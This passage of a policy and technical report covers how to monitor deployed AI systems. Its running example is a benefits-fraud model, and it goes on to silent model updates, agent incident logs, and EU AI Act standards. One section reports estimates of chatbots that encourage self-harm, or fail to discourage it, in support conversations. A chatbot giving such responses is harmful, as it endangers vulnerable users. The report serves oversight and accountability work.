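| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | How often caseworkers overrule a flag |
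| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to learn what triggers a flag |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and directives? | Whether appeals receive an answer within the legal time limit |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether eligible people stop applying |

Practitioners' questions about functionality were mostly about how to measure it, such as how to detect that a model has become stale or where to find correct answers to compare its outputs with. For compliance, they mostly asked what to measure.

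This contrast is only suggestive, because compliance came up less often than most other categories. Rao and colleagues list just two difficulties specific to it: many organisations do not check for breaches of their terms of service, and the policy landscape is complex and keeps changing. But the contrast fits the earlier finding that there are many metrics for fairness and few for accountability. An agency that can chart wrongful flags may still not know how to measure whether it respects the right to appeal.

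There is also little evidence about how well monitoring works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which present a method or tool. Of these 78, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on fixed datasets or under other controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated monitoring in a live system. Many of the 45 were vendors' websites, where one would not expect a careful trial, but buyers will still often find no proof that a monitoring tool catches real failures.

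### What each technique can cover

No single technique covers every trustworthiness principle. The table lists seven that the agency could use.

| Technique | Principles it can inform | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing inputs with an earlier period | Robustness, by showing whether conditions still match those of the original tests | Whether the outputs are accurate or fair |
| Control charts on error rates | Reliability | Whether the usual error rate is acceptable |
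| Estimating errors before outcomes arrive | Reliability, as an early warning | Whether the meaning of a correct answer has changed |
| Random audits | Reliability, including missed cases | Whether people understand or can contest decisions |
| Tracking subgroups | Fairness | Anything about groups that nobody records |
| User complaints | Transparency, accountability and ease of appeal | Error rates, or errors in the user's favour |
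| Incident reports | Safety, security and accountability | How common a harm is |

Privacy appears in the middle column only where an incident report describes a leak. Most of the other techniques make privacy harder to protect because they involve keeping more data about people.

### Comparing inputs

Staff can compare inputs immediately, because they don't need to know whether the model was right. They choose a reference month, sort its claims and the current month's claims into the same categories, and calculate how far the shares differ. A common measure is the Population Stability Index (PSI):

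PSI = the sum, over all categories, of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

In this formula, p is a category's share of claims in the reference month, q is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose unemployment claims fall from 40% to 36% of the total and child benefit claims rise from 10% to 14%, while housing and disability claims stay at 30% and 20%. The PSI is then about 0.018. Child benefit claims account for about three-quarters of it, so staff can check those claims first.

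By industry custom, a PSI below 0.10 means little change and 0.25 or more calls for action. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that these cut-offs have no statistical basis, because the PSI that chance alone produces depends on the number of claims and categories. With four categories and 10,000 claims in each month, chance would push the PSI above 0.0016 only 5% of the time, so 0.018 is almost certainly a real change. In a small office with 100 claims a month, the equivalent limit is 0.16. By custom, a PSI of 0.12 there would count as a moderate change, but it could easily be noise.

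Even with a proper statistical test, the limit for a national agency with a million claims a month would be 0.000016, and ordinary seasonal variation would exceed it constantly. The test can show that the mix of claims has changed, but not whether the change matters.

Watching many inputs at once makes false alarms more likely. In a simulation with 22 inputs and a fixed cut-off, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) found that alarms appeared before the researchers introduced any change and did not track the size of the change afterwards. Ba recommends a standard correction that limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

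A more serious weakness is that the PSI misses concept drift, in which the right answer changes while the inputs stay the same. Suppose parliament raises the limit on claimants' savings. The same people submit the same claims, but some that used to be irregular are now legitimate. The model still flags them, and the PSI stays near zero because the inputs have not changed.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested monitoring without outcomes on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial changes. A combination of indicators detected the changes to the inputs every time, but did not detect concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. A better detector of the same kind could not fix this, because the data it uses contain no trace of the change. Yet Naveed and colleagues found that only two of 94 sources monitor concept drift.

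### Control charts on error rates

To catch concept drift, the agency has to compare the model's flags with what reviewers later find. A control chart helps staff tell a real rise in errors from chance variation. They calculate the usual error rate r and its standard error, which for n cases is the square root of r(1 − r)/n, and set an alarm three standard errors above the usual rate.

| Wrongful flags in one month | Group A | Group B |
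|---|---:|---:|
| Legitimate claims | 7,840 | 1,920 |
| Usual rate | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Standard error (percentage points) | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Alarm sounds above | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Relative rise needed | 26% | 37% |
| Chance of an alarm in the first month if the rate rises by a third | 76% | 40% |

If nothing has changed, and the usual rates are known, each alarm would go off by chance in only about two months out of a thousand. In practice, the agency would estimate those rates from more than one month. But the rate has to rise proportionally more in the smaller group before anyone notices. If the model became a third worse for everyone, staff would probably learn about Group A that month but might not learn about Group B until later.

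An alarm's sensitivity depends on how many wrongful flags staff expect to see, which is 128 a month in Group A and 64 in Group B. Using two months of data for Group B would raise its expected number to 128 and make the two alarms equally sensitive.

Checking more often makes small increases harder to detect. With weekly figures, Group B's alarm would not sound until the rate reached about 5.9%, a rise of more than three-quarters. Weekly checks are still worthwhile because a faulty update could triple the rate overnight, but they would miss slower damage. A monitoring schedule such as R-BED's must therefore also account for how many cases arrive between checks.

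A different chart can catch small, lasting changes sooner. If Group B's rate rose by a fifth, to 4.0%, and stayed there, the monthly alarm would take about nine months on average to sound. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes cumulative-sum charts as a way to catch such gradual changes, and the 2025 review reports that researchers have used them for medical AI. The agency could keep a running total for Group B. Each month, staff would add the number of wrongful flags minus 70, reset the total to zero if it became negative, and sound the alarm if it reached 26. The usual 64 flags a month would keep the total near zero. At the higher rate, there would be about 77 flags a month, so the total would grow by roughly seven a month and the alarm would sound after four or five months on average.

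None of these charts would show that Group B's rate was too high from the start. Group B's rate could rise to 4.5% while Group A's stayed at 1.6%, without setting off the monthly alarm. Legitimate claimants in Group B would then be 2.8 times as likely as those in Group A to face a needless review, although the agency's limit for that ratio is 1.25. The agency should therefore check the ratio against its limit as well as checking each rate for change.

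### Tracking smaller groups

The problem is worse for smaller groups. Suppose 200 of Group B's legitimate claims each month come from disabled people, with the same usual rate of 3.3%. The alarm for this subgroup would sound only if the rate rose above 7.1%, more than double its usual level. If the agency tracked forty such subgroups, it would also average at least one false alarm a year.

The agency could pool several months of data for the smallest groups and accept a slower warning, or look for clusters of errors without defining the groups in advance. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) proposes charting the average of only the largest prediction errors, so that good results elsewhere can't hide a badly affected part of the population. This could reveal a problem in a group that nobody had thought to track, such as self-employed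 parents. But staff would still have to find out who was affected and whether the reason was unfair, and they can't do either without the relevant information about claimants.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

Measuring a system's error rate requires knowing the right answers, called the ground truth or labels. According to Solozobov, payment card fraud may take days or weeks to come to light, and some medical outcomes take years. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, an alarm sounded soon after the model got worse when labels arrived immediately, but it never sounded during the simulated period when labels were delayed by months or years, as is realistic for mental health outcomes.

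The benefits agency would learn most outcomes for flagged claims within weeks, but some would change months later on appeal. Early figures could also make the model look worse than it is if reviewers quickly clear obviously legitimate claims and take longer over difficult ones, because the first verdicts would then include too many legitimate claims. As a simple precaution, the agency could compare each month's claims after the same amount of time, for example March's claims after 30 days with February's after 30 days.

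The agency could also estimate errors before the outcomes are known. If the model gives each flagged claim a probability of being irregular, and those probabilities have been accurate in the past, their average estimates the model's precision. But this method is unreliable under concept drift. Solozobov notes that such estimates typically become too optimistic just when an accurate one matters most. After the change to the savings rule, for example, the model might still give flagged claims an average probability of 50% when only 30% were irregular.

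Monitoring can also use a substitute for the outcome. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports. Software compares these diagnoses with the predictions of an AI that reads scans, and people inspect the disagreements. The extracted diagnoses can also be wrong, so someone has to check a sample of them.

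The AI's advice may also affect the outcome people later use to judge it. If caseworkers expect flagged claims to be irregular, they may find irregularities they would otherwise have overlooked or excused, which would make the model look more precise. To measure this effect, the agency could mix some unflagged claims into the caseworkers' queue without telling them which are which.

### Auditing what the model did not flag

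Without audits, the agency can't see the 48 irregular claims a month that the model misses. If that number doubled to 96, staff would see only that correct flags had fallen from 192 to 144, which could equally mean that fewer people were submitting irregular claims.

Reviewing a random sample of the 9,616 unflagged claims would reveal the difference only if the sample were large. An audit of 500 would find 2.5 missed claims on average and would have an 8% chance of finding none. If it found two, the total missed that month could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 138. The model's detection rate could then be anywhere from 58% to 97%, which is too wide a range to support a decision.

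To estimate the share of missed claims to within half its value, the agency would need about 3,000 audits. At 500 a month, that would take six months and more than double the number of claims that staff review. The agency could therefore realistically produce the estimate every six months, but not every month. Over six months, it would find about 15 missed claims at the current rate and about 30 if the rate doubled, which would probably be enough to trigger a three-standard-error alarm.

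Even this gives little evidence about fairness. A simple random sample of 500 would include only about 97 unflagged claims from Group B, and on average fewer than one of them would be a missed claim. The agency could sample Group B more heavily and adjust the totals afterwards. It could also concentrate on claims that the model almost flagged, where misses are probably more common. But it should sample some claims from every range of scores, because the most worrying misses may be those that the model rated as safe.

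Audits can burden claimants too. If each audit delayed a payment, the agency would impose nearly 500 needless reviews a month to check a model that causes 192 such reviews. The agency should therefore audit claims after paying them.

### Complaints and incident reports

The agency can read complaints to learn about harms that do not appear in an error rate. For example, a claimant might receive a letter that nobody could understand, or spend three hours on the phone trying to find out why a payment was late.

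Counting complaints is much less useful. A participant in NIST's workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and Rao and colleagues cite research indicating that people may not report a problem if reporting is a burden or they don't know they can. Suppose the agency normally receives ten complaints a month about needless reviews, then prints a complaints number on every letter and receives twenty. The service may well have improved even though complaints doubled. Also, hardly anyone will complain when the agency pays an irregular claim.

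Counts of AI incidents across society have similar problems on a larger scale. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such a count combines how much people use a system, how often each use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. Before an incident enters a public database, someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of the incidents reaching each of these six stages passed it, the database would contain 1.6% of all incidents. If journalists became more interested and the share of recorded incidents that were reported rose from 50% to 75%, the count would rise by half with no change in harm.

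Mengesha and colleagues propose separating these influences in three steps. The analyst first writes a precise question in the form "Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [period]?" For the benefits agency, the question might be "Among legitimate claimants whose claims the model checks, how many have a payment wrongly stopped per year?"

Next, the analyst estimates both the harm and the exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) in two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of partial sources and then by experts' estimates. If the experts can't agree, or their estimates span more than a factor of a hundred, the analyst should decline to answer.

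Finally, the two trends determine a category:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too uncertain, the result is "unclassifiable".

The main worked example concerns conversations in which people in the US seek support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The risk event is a response that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. In the OECD's incident database, matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but most were duplicates or general articles. After the researchers removed these, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025.

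The researchers then combined company figures, surveys and web traffic data to estimate that such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, and those with a harmful response from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a harmful response therefore fell from about 60% to 33%, which makes the trend "mitigating" even though their number grew. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave "mitigating" a weight of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%.

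The example is a good argument against reading raw counts as rates, but it is weaker evidence that chatbots became safer. The improvement comes almost entirely from figures that OpenAI published about its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every company's chatbot. They also assumed that the same share of users had such conversations in both years, so their exposure trend only reflects the change in the number of users. Rates of intentional harm are even harder to estimate, because attackers don't report their failed attempts. The researchers could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

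The benefits agency knows how many claims its model checks, which the public databases don't record. A regulator could ask every agency to report that number along with its incidents, which would at least remove the uncertainty about how much each system is used.

### When an alarm sounds

One participant in NIST's workshops complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another asked who could act on a finding. Naveed and colleagues found a similar gap in their review. Software does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still do most of the investigating. The difficulty sources reported most often was tracing a fault to its cause, followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills.

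Suppose the number of wrongful flags in Group B rises from 64 to 96, which sets off the alarm. Staff should first check the total number of flags in that group, which is normally 128. If the total has risen to 160, the model is flagging more claims, perhaps because the claims have changed or the supplier has updated the model. If the total is still 128, reviewers are clearing more of the flagged claims. Either the model has become less precise or the reviewers have become more lenient, and a second set of reviewers could re-check a sample to find out which.

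The plan should also name who carries out these checks, how long they have, and what happens to claimants in the meantime. If the investigation takes a month, another 96 legitimate claimants in Group B may face needless reviews. The agency could avoid some of that harm by continuing to pay everyone in the group until it finds the cause.

### Generative systems and agents

Suppose the agency also buys an AI assistant that writes letters to claimants and is built on another company's language model. Its letters vary even when the facts are the same, and there is no single correct letter to compare them with. Staff would have to define specific errors, such as a wrong deadline or a missing explanation of the right to appeal, and have people or another model check for them. If a model does the checking, the agency also needs to know how often it is wrong.

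The language model can also change without the agency's knowledge. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined public documents and standard access to models from nine AI providers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general model name currently referred to. DeepSeek, for example, used the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. No provider published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model in use was the one in its safety evaluations. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. The study shows that outsiders would struggle to notice undisclosed changes, but not how often providers make them.

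Faults in the surrounding infrastructure can have the same effect. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to one service. It recommends that organisations test each update against their own standards and block any that fail. They can do this only if the provider lets them stay on the old version in the meantime.

Outsiders can cheaply detect some hidden changes to a language model. These models assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some providers reveal these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly requests a single token and checks whether its average log probability has shifted. The test could detect a change as small as a single additional training step, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. A test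 this sensitive will also pick up harmless changes, so it is best used to decide when to run more expensive checks.

One such check is to give the old and new versions the same saved requests and count how often the outcome differs. *RADE* (2026) suggests this for outcomes such as answering, declining or referring the case to a person. Because the same version can give different outputs for the same request, the agency should also run the old version twice. If outcomes differ on 2% of requests between the two old runs and on 5% between the old and new versions, the update has probably changed something. This count would still miss a letter that goes out as before but with the wrong deadline, as *RADE* acknowledges, so staff also have to check what the letters say.

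AI agents create a further problem because they act in a series of steps. An agent that reads a claim, searches a database and then stops a payment could go wrong at any step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three kinds of information that investigators need: logs of what the agent did, system documentation and access, and details of the tools the agent used. Public incident databases rarely contain this information.

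The information may also be split among several organizations. The benefits agency would have the claim and the final letter, the assistant's supplier would have the instructions it gave the model, the model's developer would know which version ran, and a database company would have the search records. Each could truthfully report finding nothing wrong in its own logs. Rao and colleagues found that privacy promises to business customers may prevent companies from sharing such records, and that employees sometimes use AI through personal accounts, which leaves their employer with no record.

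Privacy limits how much logs can record. Logs of an assistant's work would contain claimants' illnesses, debts and family circumstances. Removing names helps, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data with this kind of protection. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep detailed records and give them to investigators on request, instead of putting everything in incident reports. This exposes less information, though anyone who breaks into the stored logs could still read them.

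Before signing a contract, the agency could require a fixed model version, notice of every update, and the right to see the logs behind a disputed decision. The contract should also state how long each company keeps its logs. If claimants have six months to appeal and the supplier deletes its logs after 30 days, the evidence will often be gone before anyone asks for it.

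## Do the EU AI Act and its standards supply measurable requirements?

The benefits agency's supplier could refuse to give notice of updates or access to logs. If the agency is in an EU country, the EU's AI Act may eventually help. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems to test them, keep records and monitor them in use. A provider is a company or public body that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

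The EU AI Act's duties are legally binding, unlike ALTAI or NIST's framework. But the Act does not specify how accurate or fair a system must be. It leaves most of that to providers and to technical standards, and most of the standards are unfinished.

### From principles to legal duties

A system can count as high-risk in two ways, as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* explains. It may be a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or its purpose may be listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes education, law enforcement, border control and access to essential public services. The agency's model would probably belong to this second, "stand-alone" group.

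A provider may also conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. The provider must then document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The law firm Cooley reports that the European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form. Registration is a useful safeguard against misclassification because authorities will at least know which providers have exempted themselves.

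For high-risk systems, Articles 9 to 15 turn most of the seven requirements from the 2019 European guidelines into legal duties. The match is loose, since one article may cover several requirements.

| Article | Duty | Closest 2019 requirement | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks | Robustness and safety | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10 | Control the quality of data, including checks for bias | Fairness; privacy and sound handling of data | How much bias is too much |
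| 11 | Write technical documentation | Accountability | How strong the evidence in it must be |
| 12 | Keep automatic logs | Transparency; accountability | Which events to log, for most systems |
| 13 | Give organisations that use the system clear information | Transparency | How well their staff must understand it |
| 14 | Allow for human oversight | Human agency and oversight | How many errors people must catch |
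| 15 | Achieve accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Robustness and safety | What level is enough |

The AI Act has no article dedicated to the well-being of society and the environment. A recital only encourages providers to adopt further requirements from the guidelines voluntarily.

Article 15 comes closest to requiring a measurement. It requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but gives no figure. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use.

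The agency's supplier could therefore declare an accuracy of 97.6%, the same accuracy as a model that flags nothing would have. The supplier has to justify its metrics in the technical documentation, so an authority that read it could object that accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. But the two would then be arguing over what "appropriate" means, because the law sets no limit to compare the system with.

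### Who checks

Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, it must undergo a conformity assessment to demonstrate that it meets these requirements. In some cases the assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a government has approved for the task. If the system passes, the provider can attach the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
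|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, apart from biometric ones | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider or a notified body |
| Regulated products that contain high-risk AI | The manufacturer or a notified body, depending on the product's own safety law |

The supplier of the agency's model would therefore assess it without any outside check. The supplier's evidence would be at I0, the lowest level on R-BED's scale of independence. If the agency had built the model itself, it would be the provider and would assess its own work. Either way, as a public body using the system, the agency must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. The EU's AI Office has to supply a questionnaire for that assessment.

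For regulated products, who does the assessment can depend on whether standards exist. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps this option only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. Until such standards or specifications exist, the manufacturer will need a notified body to assess the product.

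Few notified bodies may have the right skills. The Omnibus lets bodies that already assess medical devices and other products also assess the AI in them, if their existing approval included a check of certain conditions. These bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Each application must specify which kinds of AI the body can assess, with separate codes for generative AI and for emerging types such as agents, so a body qualified to assess image classifiers will not automatically be allowed to assess chatbots.

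### The 2026 delay

None of the duties in Articles 9 to 15 apply yet, because the Omnibus postponed them.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| In regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council gave missing standards as one of the main reasons for postponing the obligations. Another was that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. Without the postponement, providers would have had to prove compliance before anyone had settled what evidence would demonstrate it.

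According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028. A system already in use when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The agency could therefore keep its present model for more than three and a half years before the requirements apply to it.

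A private company could keep an old system indefinitely, and a provider could go on selling new copies of the same type and model. This avoids forcing providers to reassess thousands of working systems at once, but it gives them a reason not to improve those systems. If an insurer redesigned an old model to make its errors more equal between groups, it might have to meet every requirement in the Act, while a competitor that left its model alone would not.

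### What harmonised standards add

The European Commission says harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. It requests them from the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC for AI. A joint committee of experts from industry, society and academia writes the drafts. The Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if the text reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

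Providers that follow a cited standard gain a presumption of conformity, so an authority that thinks their system breaks the law has to prove it. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

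At the start of December 2026, only the quality management standard had reached the *Official Journal*. The table compares it with two of the drafts.

| Standard | Subject | Stage | In the *Official Journal*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Finished | Yes, since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 | No |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 | No |

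On 30 July, CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it had published the quality management standard. The Commission cited the standard 11 weeks later, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

A quality management system is the set of procedures a provider uses to make sure it follows the rules. ISO/IEC 42001 already covers AI management, but the Commission decided that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's. In an October 2025 draft of the new standard, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, quality means compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. The draft has sections on changes to a system, monitoring after release and serious incidents, and an annex on consulting people about their fundamental rights.

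A supplier that follows EN 18286 can presume that its procedures are adequate, but not that its model is accurate enough for Article 15, because the standard covers the organisation rather than the performance of any one model.

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) deals more directly with the AI system. Under the draft, a provider identifies hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. The provider then adds controls, checks that they work, and judges the remaining risk. The criteria must be objective, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

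The agency's supplier could satisfy this with the limit of 1.25 on the ratio of wrongful flags between the groups, while another supplier could use a limit of 2.5. The model's ratio of 2.04 would exceed the first limit but meet the second.

The draft still improves on the broad frameworks. An organisation can adopt a fairness item from NIST's framework without setting a tolerance, but a provider that follows the draft must set criteria, test the system and record what it did. The draft also has annexes on objective evidence for the criteria and on how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights. An official could at least ask the second supplier how it arrived at 2.5.

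### One framework becomes several parts

The measures for Article 15 should come from standards on accuracy and robustness, but it is surprisingly hard to find out even what number these will have. CEN and CENELEC originally planned a single "AI trustworthiness framework", prEN 18229, and later divided it into parts. The published entries for the parts disagree:

| Source | Part | Title | What the description covers |
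|---|---:|---|---|
| Logging draft, May 2026 | 1 | Logging | Logging |
| Risk management draft, May 2026 | 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | (Cites the title only) |
| German standards institute | 1 | Logging | The original general framework |
| German standards institute | 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency |
| StandICT.eu | 4 | Accuracy | Accuracy |

The entries make sense if the framework was divided twice. The first division would have put logging, transparency and human oversight in Part 1, and accuracy and robustness in Part 2. The second would have given each subject its own part. The Part 2 entry from the German institute DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), would then have a new description under an old title. The *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from StandICT.eu, an EU-backed programme for standards experts, would reflect the newer numbering.

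On that reading, Part 1 covers logging, Part 2 transparency and Part 4 accuracy, so Part 3 probably covers human oversight. Only Part 1 is certain, because its draft is public. Until the other drafts are public, references to a part should give its subject as well as its number.

The timetable is a bigger problem than the numbering. DIN dates the German draft of Part 1 to July 2026, and CEN's catalogue gives May 2027 as the expected date for the finished standard, ten months later. The German draft of Part 2 is due in January 2027. If Part 2 also took ten months, it would be finished in November 2027, only weeks before the duties for stand-alone systems begin, and the Commission would still have to review it.

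The original framework was also supposed to include a method for adapting general requirements to particular sectors and uses. This would have helped the benefits agency, which has general requirements but no agreed way to apply them to welfare claims. The scope of the logging draft does not mention such a method, although some of the draft's requirements depend on the harm a system could cause.

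### Traceability levels

CEN's logging draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, requires systems to record events automatically. The logs should help people notice new risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it. An "event" can be an expected change that did not happen, so a missed benefit payment could count.

Under the Act's logging rules, a system is traceable if someone can reconstruct from its logs how it was working. The reconstruction must be good enough for the provider or an authority to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is easier to test than an "appropriate" level of accuracy, because an inspector could pick one disputed claim and check whether the provider can work out what happened.

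How much traceability a system needs depends on the harm it could cause. The provider lists the situations in which the system could hurt someone, then answers a table of questions about them, and some answers add specific requirements. For example, if any of the harm is irreversible, which is the first question, the provider must keep logs long enough to identify the harm and attribute it.

For the agency's model, the answer is probably yes, since a family whose payments stop could lose its home. The Act sets a general minimum of six months for keeping logs. But if claimants have six months to appeal and the agency takes another four to decide, the logs could be deleted before the case is decided. Under the draft, the supplier would have to keep them for at least ten months. The draft does not state that number, but anyone who knows the appeal rules could calculate it and check whether the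 supplier complies.

This design avoids a weakness of Canada's questionnaire, where low scores in other areas can offset a severe effect on people. A single irreversible harm triggers the longer retention period regardless of the other answers. However, the provider still supplies the answers, so a provider that considered only the delayed payment, and not the eviction that might follow, could describe the harm as reversible and delete its logs sooner.

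### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires providers to keep checking that a high-risk system complies with the Act. They must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime (wording reproduced in SpringLex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*, 2024). This monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities. Neither article specifies which indicators to track or how large a change should cause concern.

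The Commission was supposed to supply more detail in a binding template for monitoring plans, due in February 2026. The European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to adopt one and instead required it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin. Providers must still write a plan and include it in their technical documentation.

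The stated advantage is that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisation, which is reasonable because a benefits model and a heart monitor need different plans. But a common format could have left the choice of indicators open while requiring every provider to state the indicator, the limit, the frequency and the person responsible. Without a common format, an authority comparing five suppliers of benefits models may receive five plans that cover different things.

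It is also unclear when the monitoring duties begin. Digital Policy Alert reads the amended law as applying Articles 72 and 73 to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2026. The text partly supports this, since the Omnibus postponed only part of the Act and these articles are outside that part. But the Omnibus postponed both the rules that define which systems are high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check, so a provider that started monitoring now would have no applicable requirements to monitor against.

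The Omnibus did make it easier to compare error rates between ethnic groups. For this comparison, the agency needs to know claimants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to organisations that use the systems, where the processing is strictly necessary.

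The conditions limit how useful the data will be for monitoring:

- The agency can't pass the records to anyone else, including its supplier. It would have to calculate the error rates itself and send only the totals.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, although it would need similar data later to check that the problem had not returned.
- It has permission to look for bias, but this part of the law does not oblige it to do so.

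### When is it still the same system?

A conformity assessment covers a system as it was at one time, so the Act treats a system as new, and requires a new assessment, after a substantial modification. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for and assess in advance, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

This rule is hard to apply when the requirements set no numerical limits. Suppose an unplanned update raises the rate of wrongful flags in Group B from 3.3% to 4.5%. If the supplier had set its own limit at 3.5%, the update has clearly affected compliance, but with a limit of 5% the supplier can argue that nothing important has changed. A supplier that sets itself a stricter limit is therefore more likely to have to pay for a new assessment.

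*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, a conceptual paper from May 2026, argues that the Act deals with changes over time reasonably well but has no test for whether two stand-alone systems in use at the same time count as the same system. Suppose a company sells one housing model to fifty towns under several product names, and one town discovers that it wrongly rejects disabled applicants. The Act does not settle whether the evidence from that town, or an order to fix the problem, applies to the other towns. Laws on medicines and medical devices have rules for when one product is similar enough to another to rely on its evidence.

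The paper proposes that two systems are the same if three things match:

1. what they are for;
2. their "trustworthiness profile", meaning the list of qualities that the provider promises, with metrics and limits;
3. their "trustworthiness level", meaning how well they currently keep those promises.

The same test applies to one system at two times. In one of the paper's examples, a company retrains a hospital triage system for about a month during a disease outbreak, and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Accuracy stays stable and the company insists the system is the same. But the promises have changed, so under the proposed test it is a different system unless the company had planned the changes.

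To avoid a reassessment after every small fluctuation, a provider would combine qualities such as accuracy and safety into a few overall levels, for instance high, medium and low. Only a fall to a lower level could lead to a new assessment. The provider would have to declare and justify how it calculates the levels, so that authorities could check its reasoning and compare providers.

Published declarations of this kind would help the agency even if nobody used them to decide which systems are the same. The proposal has some weaknesses as a test of sameness, including that a vendor can influence the result by choosing what to promise. In another of the paper's examples, two face-recognition systems for airports are equally accurate, but one is faster and its vendor wants to charge more for it. Whether they count as the same depends on whether the profile includes speed.

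Combined levels also have the same weakness as average grades, and the proposal does not require a minimum for each quality.

The test also fits some purposes better than others. Suppose the housing model performs slightly worse in one town because the applicants there are different. The two towns' systems might then have different levels and count as different systems, even though a fault in the shared model would affect both. For recalls and incident reports, it would be more useful to know which systems contain the same version of the same component. Matching promises and results matter more to a buyer comparing two bids.

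All of this assumes that the provider knows when its system has changed. The provider of the agency's letter-writing assistant depends on another firm's language model, which may change without notice. If the assistant counts as high-risk, the provider and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Breaching this duty can lead to a fine. The duty does not specifically mention update notices, but the provider would have a good argument that it needs them to detect substantial modifications.

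### Paperwork or false precision?

EN 18286 and the risk management draft are process standards, which specify the steps a provider should take but not the results it should reach. Supporters see this as a strength. ANEC, a consumer organisation that helped to write EN 18286, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* that the standard turns legal requirements into practical processes that people can verify, and expects this to strengthen safeguards for consumers.

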